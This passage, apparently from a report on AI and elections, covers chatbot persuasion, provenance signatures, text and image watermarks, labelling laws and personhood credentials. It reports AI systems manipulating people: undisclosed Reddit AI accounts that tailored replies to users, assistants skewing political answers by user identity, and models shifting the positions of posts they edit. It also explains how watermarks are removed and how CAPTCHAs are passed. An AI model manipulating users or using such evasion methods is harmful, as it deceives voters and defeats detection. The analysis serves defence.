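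Both writers' arguments depend on attention staying scarce. That assumption seems safe for strangers who text voters, but less safe for an assistant that people consult every day.

### Operations that nobody has detected

Analysts can judge only the operations that someone has caught, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms might have gone unnoticed, while others might have been quietly stopped. He said the people targeted have "an incentive not to publicise such information". Private messaging apps are especially hard to monitor. The US government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units, but Meta and other social media companies have reduced the teams that police their platforms.

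University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on a Reddit forum for four months without its moderators finding out. The experiment's AI accounts tailored their replies to each person's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they guessed from earlier posts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments.

Such cases show that small operations can hide, but one large enough to change a national election result would have to reach many people. Its messages would be public even if their source was secret, and researchers could notice a sudden wave of them. A hidden campaign is more plausible in a small forum or a local race, where influencing a few hundred people can make a difference and hardly anyone is checking for manipulation.

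### Voters who ask a chatbot

Some voters already bring their questions to an AI, so nobody has to win their attention. Campaigns & Elections' *The 'Do My Own Research' Voter Has a New Research Assistant* cites a Pew Research finding that 79% of Americans under 30 at least occasionally see AI summaries when they search for information. About half find the summaries somewhat trustworthy. Someone who wants to influence these voters can try to influence what the AI reads.

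This can happen without any deception. The same article describes a test in which its writers asked Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the 2025 Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey, would do about healthcare. The answer cited nothing from his website, and its sources included two organisations that had endorsed his opponent. The writers blamed his site's design for making his policies hard for an AI system to find. A voter reading the summary would have little reason to suspect that it relied on his opponent's supporters.

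AI persuasion can also happen through fake videos. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Its author, Jessica Brandt, who formerly led the US government's centre on foreign influence, links the video to Russia and argues that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social media post could. Her reasoning is sound, since people ask chatbots to find out whether something is true. But the episode doesn't show how many voters read or believed what the tools wrote.

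*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants' political biases also depended on who was asking. It used 7,500 scripted conversations in which users differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking the same question on a given topic. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. An assistant's leaning could change between versions of the model. A developer could therefore alter the political advice that millions of people receive without telling them.

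Kalla argues that chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, but a voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to support has started one herself. Still, Kalla's stealth chatbot argued its case whenever its topic came up, which would include times when a user asked about it, and its average effect was small. People may ask about candidates far more often in the week before an election than about an economic policy in an ordinary month, and a field experiment during a campaign could show how much difference that makes.

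### Small shifts that accumulate

People also use AI to write and explain political posts, and a slight bias in those tools could reach everyone who reads the result. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* describes a 2026 study by the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute. The researchers asked language models from several companies to "improve" people's posts on contested subjects. The models consistently changed the positions in the posts, even when told to preserve the original meaning. Different models shifted the posts in similar directions, towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty.

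They also recreated a feature on X that uses the company's AI model, Grok, to explain posts, and applied it to posts about abortion. Grok was more supportive of posts against abortion rights than of posts in favour of them. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line that told Grok to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". A platform can change the political slant of its explanations with one sentence, perhaps without meaning to.

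These results are measurements of what the models wrote. The claim that such changes could gradually move public opinion comes from simulations that combined real data on who is connected to whom on X and Facebook with modeled changes of opinion. To run any such simulation, researchers have to assume how much people change their minds after reading a post, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

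The total effect of AI-edited posts depends on whether people hold on to some of their original views. Suppose AI rewriting shifts the average post by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and every week each person adopts the average view in the posts they read. Opinion then moves by 0.1 points a week, or 5.2 points in a year, and continues at that rate. Now suppose instead that each person's new view is 90% what they read and 10% what they originally thought. The pull of the original view grows as opinion moves away from it, so the total shift never exceeds 0.9 points. AI's effects fade in experiments, which suggests that people do drift back towards their earlier views and favours the smaller figure. However, the persuasion in those experiments ended after a conversation or two, while AI-edited posts would keep arriving.

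A bias that many models share is also harder to counteract than a campaign. When two parties text the same voters, their effects may largely cancel out, but if most writing tools lean the same way on gun control, people on both sides will publish posts that lean that way too. Nobody has measured whether readers of such posts change their minds. A platform could find out by giving a writing tool to randomly chosen communities and surveying their members, including those who never use it, over the following year.

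## Proving where images, video and text came from

The voter who wonders about the video of the candidate could look for three kinds of evidence. A camera or editing program can sign a file when creating or changing it. An AI system can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in whatever it produces. If the file has neither, software or a viewer can examine it for signs that AI made it.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
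|---|---|---|
| Signing | A particular device or program signed this exact file | Very little, since most genuine files have no signature |
| Watermarking | A particular AI system probably helped to make the content | Little, since many AI systems add no watermark and editing can remove one |
| Detection | The content resembles AI output | The content doesn't resemble the AI output that the detector knows |

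Damaging a watermark to hide a picture's origin is usually easier than obtaining a valid signature to pass off a fake as a signed photograph. Signing is therefore better suited to protecting genuine footage from false claims that it is fake, while watermarks mostly identify AI content whose makers don't mind people knowing it is AI-generated.

### One photograph from camera to viewer

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a candidate accepting an envelope. Her camera follows C2PA, a standard for provenance records that takes its name from the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The picture then goes through five steps:

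1. Capture: the camera takes the picture and adds a few statements about it, such as the time and the camera model.
2. Hash: the camera runs the picture's data through a formula that produces a short number, called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
3. Signature: the camera lists the hashes of the picture and the statements, and signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. It attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the matching public key.
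4. Edit history: an editor at the newspaper crops the picture, which changes its hash. The editing program records the crop, links to the camera's record and signs the new version with its own key.
5. Check: the reader's software recalculates the hash and uses the public key to test the signature. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and that nobody has cancelled it.

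C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technology, including X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity to browsers. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, is meant to make files tamper-evident. Anyone can still alter a signed photograph or delete its record, but an altered photograph will no longer match the signature.

If the signing key is still secret and the camera works properly, a valid signature proves which device or program signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that an envelope in the picture contained a bribe. The photographer could have staged the scene, or somebody could share the genuine picture with a false caption. A camera will also sign a photograph of a fake image displayed on a screen.

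Even so, a signature can weaken a false claim that a real video is fake. In the earlier calculation, the viewer's belief in the bribe depended on f, the chance that an equally convincing video would appear if there had been no bribe. A signature from a reliable camera lowers f, because a forger would have to stage the event or defeat the camera's security. If f falls from 0.3 to 0.01, belief in the bribe should rise from 0.59 to 0.98.

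### A camera that signed a fake

In September 2025 Adam Horshack, a contributor to the website Nikon Rumors, showed that Nikon's Z6 III would sign a picture it hadn't taken. The flaw was in a mode that combines several exposures into one picture. He used it to get a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

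Nikon paused its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. But the pause only stopped new users from installing certificates, and heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the forged pictures. Revoking a certificate has no effect on sites that don't check whether it has been revoked, and it can also invalidate genuine photographs signed by the same cameras.

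Whoever produced the pug exploited a weakness in the camera's software and did not have to break the cryptography. Every manufacturer that joins the system adds more software that could fail in the same way, so a viewer who sees a valid signature still has to consider how reliable the signer is.

### Platforms often lose or hide the record

Most people would see the envelope photograph on a social network, where its record helps them only if the network keeps and displays it. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight major platforms, and all eight removed the data that identified it as synthetic, according to the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and it hid the notice in the description.

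Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content as they have promised. It published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that in a later audit, from March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

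Part of the problem is that companies record the same fact in different places. IPTC maintains the standard for photo metadata in the news industry. Its *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's image generator uses a field in that standard which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't read. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. These faults look fairly easy to fix if the companies want to.

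The audits tested only AI-made posts. They did not test whether a signed, genuine photograph reaches viewers with its record intact, which matters more for rebutting a politician who falsely calls it a deepfake. A platform that strips the record from an AI video will probably strip it from a photograph too.

Honest users also lose records by accident. Changing the file format, resizing the picture or taking a screenshot can break or remove the record, as OpenAI notes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). When The Decoder tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, a video saved with the download button kept its record, but a copy saved through the browser had none (*ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*). One remedy is to also put a watermark in the picture itself, which software can use to find a stored copy of the record if the original is lost.

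### The green-list watermark for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed hiding a pattern in these choices. Before each choice, software uses the preceding token and a secret rule to put a fixed share of the vocabulary on a "green list", then slightly raises the scores of the tokens on it. The list changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

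In most tests for their follow-up paper, a quarter of the vocabulary was green and each green token's score rose by 2. This multiplies a green token's odds by e², or about 7.4. If "warm" and "cool" are equally likely and only "warm" is green, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if a token that isn't green has a probability of 99.9%, a lone green alternative rises only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. The watermark therefore affects style much more than facts.

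The detector needs the secret rule but not the language model. It works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

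If γ is 0.25, a passage of 200 tokens would have about 50 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A passage with 90 green tokens has 40 more than that, so z is 40 ÷ 6.1, or about 6.5. If each token were an independent draw, ordinary human writing would score this high less than once in a billion passages. Repeated phrases break that assumption and can exaggerate the result.

Rewriting weakens the pattern because the new words are green only by chance. The follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), gives the length of text that a detector then needs:

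T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

Here ε is the excess of green tokens as a fraction of the number expected by chance. In the example, 90 is 80% more than 50, so ε is 0.8, and a detector that flags text at z = 4 needs 75 tokens. If rewriting reduced ε to 0.2, the detector would need 1,200.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked passages and try to remove the mark. On average, the detector needed 800 tokens, or about 600 words, of the rewritten text to find the mark with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Few replies under a video are that long. A text watermark may identify a lightly edited news article but miss a swarm of AI accounts that post two sentences at a time.

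### The watermarks that AI companies now use

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and belongs to a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Some other watermarks use a "green list" of words that the model is made more likely to choose. Aaronson's approach instead settles each word choice with a secret key and the few words before it, in place of a random number, so the model has no lasting preference for particular words. When Google DeepMind used SynthID-Text on some answers from its Gemini chatbot, users rated them about as well as unmarked ones.

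All of these methods work only where the writer can choose between acceptable words. A sentence that names Newton's most famous book leaves little room for a watermark because only one title is correct, and much computer code is similarly constrained. Anthropic adds that a text Claude has only proofread will contain little of the pattern, whereas a translation by Claude will contain it throughout. A refugee's truthful account could therefore test positive because Claude translated it, and a lie written by a person might test negative even though Claude proofread it.

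Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI chose its own method, textGrain, for ChatGPT text in the European Union. Developers decide how much of the text's unpredictability the watermark may use, balancing a stronger signal against variety in the wording. The table gives OpenAI's own results, taken from Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*. OpenAI set the detector to a threshold at which it mistakenly flags 1% of unwatermarked passages.

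| Watermarked text | Share that the detector found |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% |
| 400 tokens in a separate editing test, before editing | 92% |
| The same test, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same test, with up to 25% of words replaced | 17% |

A student tidying up an essay could make changes this large without trying to hide anything. The detector is also open only to approved researchers and expert organisations at first, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*, so the voter can't use it on the replies she reads. A public detector would help her, but it would also let a forger check whether his edits had removed the watermark.

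Pictures, sound and video have more room for a hidden watermark than text does. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes pixels or sound frequencies too slightly for people to notice, but a detector can often find the changes even after cropping, compression or a screenshot. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May 2026 that SynthID had marked over 100 billion items, about ten times the figure in *SynthID Detector*, Google's announcement of its portal for checking content. The company lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

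OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, alongside signed C2PA records. Its public tool checks a file for both, and anyone can ask Google's Gemini app to look for SynthID in an image. But the 100 billion figure covers only marked items, and the share of all AI-made content that carries a mark is unknown.

### Why a determined forger can remove a watermark

Open models limit every watermarking system of this kind, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Paraphrasing is also a general limit, because software that adds no watermark can rewrite watermarked text, and the pattern fades as the wording changes.

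Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, no strong watermark can exist. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the content.

Their argument assumes that the attacker can tell whether an altered text is still good, and can make small random changes that often leave it good. She makes a change, keeps it if the text is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the text has changed so much that it is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same request. A detector can't flag most of those answers without also flagging a lot of text that people might have written, so it will probably miss hers. She doesn't need to know the secret key or even the type of watermark.

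Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks for language models and on others for models that handle images. It removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality. The researchers expect the attack's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves, because better models are better at judging quality and at editing.

Watermarks are still useful despite the proof, because removing them takes effort and most people who share an AI-made picture have no reason to bother. But the proof means they work least well on the fakes that matter most, because those come from people with a motive to remove them.

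If someone could also add a watermark to genuine footage of a crime, they could claim that AI had made it and help the guilty person discredit the evidence. For this reason, a study for the European Commission (2026) lists being hard to forge among the qualities a text watermark needs.

### Detecting fakes without a signature or watermark

Detection software learns the differences between real and AI-made material from examples of both. A new generator may leave different traces, so a detector that did well on earlier fakes can fail on its output. OpenAI withdrew one of its early text detectors in the summer of 2023 because it was unreliable.

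Many people ask a chatbot whether a video is real. ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the fake videos made with Sora in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Grok attributed one AI-made video to a news programme called "Sora News", which doesn't exist, and concluded that it was authentic. Gemini also did poorly on Sora videos, but it recognised all five test images from Google's own generator, even with their visible watermarks removed. It may have detected the invisible SynthID pattern, although five images are too few to establish much. Chatbots aren't specialised detectors, so these results don't measure how well the best detection software works.

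People may not do much better when they judge by the content alone. Few of those who distrusted the forged al-Burhan recording mentioned AI, and the German participants who watched a genuine clip struggled to decide whether someone had manipulated it.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of fake videos and 95% of genuine ones, and 1% of videos are fake. Out of 10,000 videos, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine videos, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right.

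| Share of videos that are fake | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

If 1% of videos are fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine video in 2,000, instead of one in 20, for 95% of its alarms to be right. A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. When both flag a video, the chance that it is fake rises from 16% to about 78%. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

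An alarm raises the chance that a video is fake from 1% to 16%, which is a good reason to find out where the video came from. But if platforms or voters take every alarm as proof, they will discredit about five real videos for every fake the detector catches.

Text has the same problem. At textGrain's 1% error rate, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024), OpenAI raised this concern about an earlier watermark and also worried that it could be unfair to non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

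### Legal duties to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

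The dates changed shortly before the rules took effect. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 takes effect, including the disclosure duties for deepfakes and public-interest text, and the marking duty for new AI systems |
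| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty also covers AI systems that were on the market before 2 August |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay covered only the marking duty in paragraph 2. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) reported in early December that the transition had ended. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

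The Commission also published a code of practice on marking and labelling in June 2026. It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Anthropic counted about 190 signatories by August. Desmarais points out that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a mark has to work, so nobody can yet say whether a text watermark that fades after light editing is good enough.

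European law has already changed what people see outside Europe. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI applies textGrain to ChatGPT only in the EU, though developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce, offer users a visible one and give the public a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. From January 2027 the platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it, which addresses the failure that the Washington Post found. From January 2028 makers of new cameras must offer to embed such data.

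Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must also check for the hidden label and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The "suspected" label makes the uncertainty clear, but when it is based on detection alone, many genuine posts will receive it because of the base-rate problem.

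All these laws work best on companies that regulators can identify and fine. An anonymous operator who runs an open model at home has little reason to comply.

### What people may conclude from a missing label

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may start to trust whatever has none. Suppose a feed contains 300 videos, 60 of them (20%) AI-made, and the platform labels 20 of those and no genuine ones. Of the 280 unlabelled videos, 40 (14%) are AI-made. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a video is AI-made only from 20% to 14%. If she assumes every unlabelled video is genuine, she will be wrong about one in seven. A missing label should reassure her even less when a video may have been made to deceive her, because the maker of such a video will have tried to avoid a label.

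The opposite mistake is to distrust anything without a signature. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 news photographs are fake, and that a tenth of the 950 genuine ones have signatures. A viewer who believes only signed pictures avoids all 50 fakes but rejects 855 genuine photographs. Many of the rejected photographs will come from bystanders with older phones, who may be the only witnesses. If nine in ten genuine photographs had signatures, she would reject only 95, and a missing signature would be a much better reason for doubt, since about a third of the unsigned pictures would be fake.

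The experiments on AI disclosure had mixed results. Labels made no significant difference in Li and Yang's study, but the Airbnb results suggest that mixing human and AI writing can itself create suspicion. Google has warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has to comply with these rules, so it has an interest in fewer of them, but the concern is reasonable.

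A better test would randomly vary the share of AI content labelled in people's feeds, then measure whether they believe the unlabelled fakes and the unlabelled genuine posts. Meanwhile, platforms and checking tools can avoid encouraging people to believe unlabelled fakes or doubt unlabelled genuine posts. For instance, when OpenAI's public tool finds no signature or watermark, it doesn't conclude whether OpenAI's systems made the file.

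## Proving that an account belongs to a person

The voter can learn something about the video from a signature or a watermark, but nothing about who posted the dozens of replies under it. One operator could run all the accounts that posted them as an AI swarm. If the accounts only reposted what real people wrote, a detector would have no AI-made text to find. In 2017, far cruder bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission nearly 18 million comments about its internet rules, as Adler, Hitzig and colleagues recount in *Personhood credentials* (2024).

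### Puzzles that software can solve

Websites usually try to keep bots out with a CAPTCHA, a small task that is easy for people and hard for software, such as copying distorted letters or sliding a puzzle piece into place. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The table shows the percentage that the three strongest models solved.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
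|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web page | 90 | 74 | 70 |
| Page with distracting content | 79 | 66 | 70 |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62 | 24 | 37 |
| Eight kinds, with a check on how the model clicked and dragged | 24 | 45 | 26 |

People solved 93.3% of a different set of puzzles in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), and every AI system tested was still far behind. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the best model now seems close to human level on a clean page.

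Checking mouse movements still catches most attempts, and Song and colleagues conclude that AI agents can't yet reliably stand in for people on protected sites. But someone who wants fake accounts doesn't need a reliable agent, because if a site allows repeated attempts, a model that passes 24% of the time gets in after about four tries on average. Bot operators can also pay a person a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzle.

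Other common checks have similar weaknesses. Anyone can get email addresses and virtual phone numbers in bulk, and AI can fake a selfie of someone holding an identity card.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, which need not reveal who. Adler and colleagues base the idea on two things AI can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. In one version of their design, a credential works like this:

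1. Enrolment: an issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a real person and has no other credential from that issuer.
2. Secret: the applicant's phone creates a private key, which only she holds, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones.
3. Proof: when she joins a service, her phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
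4. Pseudonym: her phone combines the private key with the service's name to compute a code, called a nullifier, and the service stores it.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts (2^20 = 1,048,576). After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Similarly, the phone gives an answer that it could compute only with a private key from the list, without revealing which key it used.

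The pseudonym limits each person to one account per service:

pseudonym = H(private key, service name)

H can be a hash, like the one a camera computes before signing a photograph, and nobody can feasibly work out the input from the output. If the voter tries to open a second account on a forum, her phone produces the same code, and the forum can refuse. The proof has to cover the code too, or she could make up a new one. A dating site has a different name, so it gets a different code. Even if the forum and the dating site compare their records, they can't tell from the codes that they share a user. The issuer can't trace her either, because the codes don't reveal which key on its list produced them.

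A ban also becomes harder to evade, since a banned user who signs up again with the same credential produces the same code.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part online. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts, but an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would still need credentials from at least 200 people.

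### Identity papers, biometrics and vouching

An issuer has to be sure that nobody enrols twice, and there are three main ways to check. Issuers can also combine them.

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government identity document | Passports are hard to obtain in quantity, and many contain a signed chip | About 850 million people have no official identity document |
| Biometrics, such as an iris scan | Nearly everyone can enrol | The issuer handles sensitive data, and users have to trust its scanner |
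| Vouching by people already in the system | Needs no papers or body scans | Someone with separate circles of friends may get several credentials |

An issuer can check identity papers without making the credential traceable. It can record that somebody has used a passport number to enrol, but not which credential that person received. This prevents a second enrolment but makes a lost credential harder to replace, because the issuer doesn't know which one to cancel. Short expiry dates reduce the problem.

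The best-known biometric system is World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. The system's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's irises. In July 2024, 6 million people had enrolled this way. By April 2026, 18 million had, and they had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. World also offers weaker checks based on an official document or a selfie, so a service that uses World ID may not require an iris scan.

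### Deployment in 2026

Tinder extended its support for World ID to the United States in 2026, and Zoom and DocuSign announced that they would add it. Apps will pay World a fee for each proof that a user is human. In October, World began offering its tools to banks, as Singal reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026).

Reddit already removes about 100,000 bot or spam accounts a day, and in March it announced that it would also ask some accounts to prove that a human runs them. The check applies only to accounts that behave suspiciously, for instance by posting unusually fast (Jacobs, *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*). Users can respond with a passkey (a login key stored on a device), Face ID or World ID. Reddit treats government identity documents as a last resort (IBTimes Singapore, *Reddit Launches Bot-Detection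 Checks With Face ID, World ID Verification*).

Most of these options are weaker than a personhood credential. A passkey suggests that somebody has a device, but one person can create many passkeys. The human reviewers on the University of Zurich team could have passed a passkey check for all 34 of the team's AI accounts on Reddit. A limit of one account per person would have been a bigger obstacle.

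The European Union's digital identity wallet, a voluntary app that holds official credentials, could reach many more people. It can disclose one fact at a time, such as that the user is over 18. According to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and certain private companies must accept it a year later.

Most countries were not ready two months before the deadline. El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could launch on time. Six countries had a trial version, 17 were still working on theirs, and Bulgaria admitted it would be late. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reported that in November the Commission's register still listed no national wallet as certified.

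A wallet also isn't automatically a personhood credential. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* reports that the first version of Germany's wallet, due in January 2027, will not support pseudonymous logins. A study for the country's consumer federation found that services could link a user's activity by pooling the signed credentials they receive. Adler and colleagues' design rules out this kind of tracking.

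### Objections and replies

An operator could buy credentials from real people or steal them. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can verify any number of accounts. Limiting how many accounts a credential can verify on each service makes it less useful to a buyer. The seller also gives up her own place on the service and may be banned for what the buyer does, but a person who never uses the service loses very little by selling. If credentials sold for $20 each, 1,000 would cost $20,000, which a national influence campaign could easily pay but a spammer who earns a few cents per account could not.

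Credentials would leave out some people, including refugees and others without identity documents. Adler and colleagues suggest offering several ways to enrol and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. They add that if nothing is done, strangers may come to distrust one another by default, and that this distrust could also hurt some groups more than others.

Issuers would gain power over who can speak with credibility. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create false people for its own use. Outside audits, open software and competing issuers would help, but a user without expertise in cryptography can't check an issuer's promises herself. World's business also depends on demand for proof of humanity, which grows as AI gets better at imitating people, and Altman's other company, OpenAI, makes such AI. *Personhood credentials*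 had three lead authors, two of whom worked at OpenAI, although the paper explicitly does not endorse World ID.

A credential that hides its holder's identity protects anonymity better than uploading a passport. However, websites can still track people through their browsers, and some users may stay silent because they don't trust the cryptography. When identity checks are easy, organisations may also start to demand official identification where they never needed it before, a risk that Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* calls "over-identification". Until credentials are common, a reader who trusts only verified accounts will dismiss many real people.

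A verified account may still be run by an AI agent. Someone may reasonably want an AI assistant to sell her old bicycle online, and Adler and colleagues propose letting her use her credential to vouch for the assistant. The marketplace would know that a real person was responsible for the assistant and could suspend her if the assistant cheated buyers. World now sells tools for this purpose, and Shopify is testing them. But a dating site that wants its members to write their own messages can't tell from the credential whether a member has handed the account to an AI. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours, and would again face the problem of telling people from software by their behaviour.

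### What a verified account doesn't prove

A verified person can still post deception that an AI wrote. Reddit's checks don't prevent this, because its rules still allow AI-generated content, as The News International's *Human or bot?* notes. Adler and colleagues reply that a lone deceiver will have less success without a crowd of fake supporters. That is probably true for an unknown account, but a politician or celebrity with millions of followers doesn't need fake supporters to deceive people.

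Even with a limit of one account per person, ten verified accounts that vouch for the video may not be independent. Their owners may all have read the same false article, or the same campaign may have paid them.

Adler and colleagues propose a design and argue for it, but they did not test whether credentials reduce manipulation or make users trust one another more. They also point out that there is no standard measure of how many accounts AI runs. Without one, a platform that adopted credentials would struggle to show that they worked.

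### Checks against cloned voices

A personhood credential shows that someone is a person, but not which person, so it doesn't help a father check whether a caller who sounds like his daughter and asks for money is really her. Software can now copy a voice from a short recording, and Adler and colleagues warn that this makes voice recognition an unsafe way to log in to an account. Fraudsters have also impersonated company executives on video calls.

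The father can hang up and call his daughter on the number he already has. He shouldn't use a number the caller gives him or rely on the caller ID, which can be faked, as it was in the New Hampshire calls. Calling back works because the fraudster has copied her voice but probably doesn't control her phone. If she doesn't answer, he can try a friend or relative who may be with her. A company can likewise confirm any urgent payment request by calling a number in its own records.

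Families can also agree on a password in person and keep it out of emails and messages. The caller has to say it without hints, and "I've forgotten it" is a reason to hang up and call back. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, saying a password reveals it to anyone listening, so the family should choose a new one after using it on a doubtful call. People under stress may forget to ask for the password, and fraudsters create that stress by insisting there is no time. It is therefore safer to make a habit of calling back before sending money, however convincing the voice sounds.

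## Context notes that opposing sides accept

Suppose the candidate in the video was giving a speech in another city when he was supposedly taking the bribe. The voter couldn't learn this from a signature or a verified account, but another user could point it out in a short note under the video, with a link to a recording of the speech. The platform has to decide which notes to show, because the candidate's supporters may propose notes under every damaging video, including real ones.

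A majority vote doesn't solve this. If 80 of the 100 people who rate a note support the candidate, they can approve any note that helps him and block any that hurts him. If the two sides are the same size, the one that gets more of its members to vote wins.

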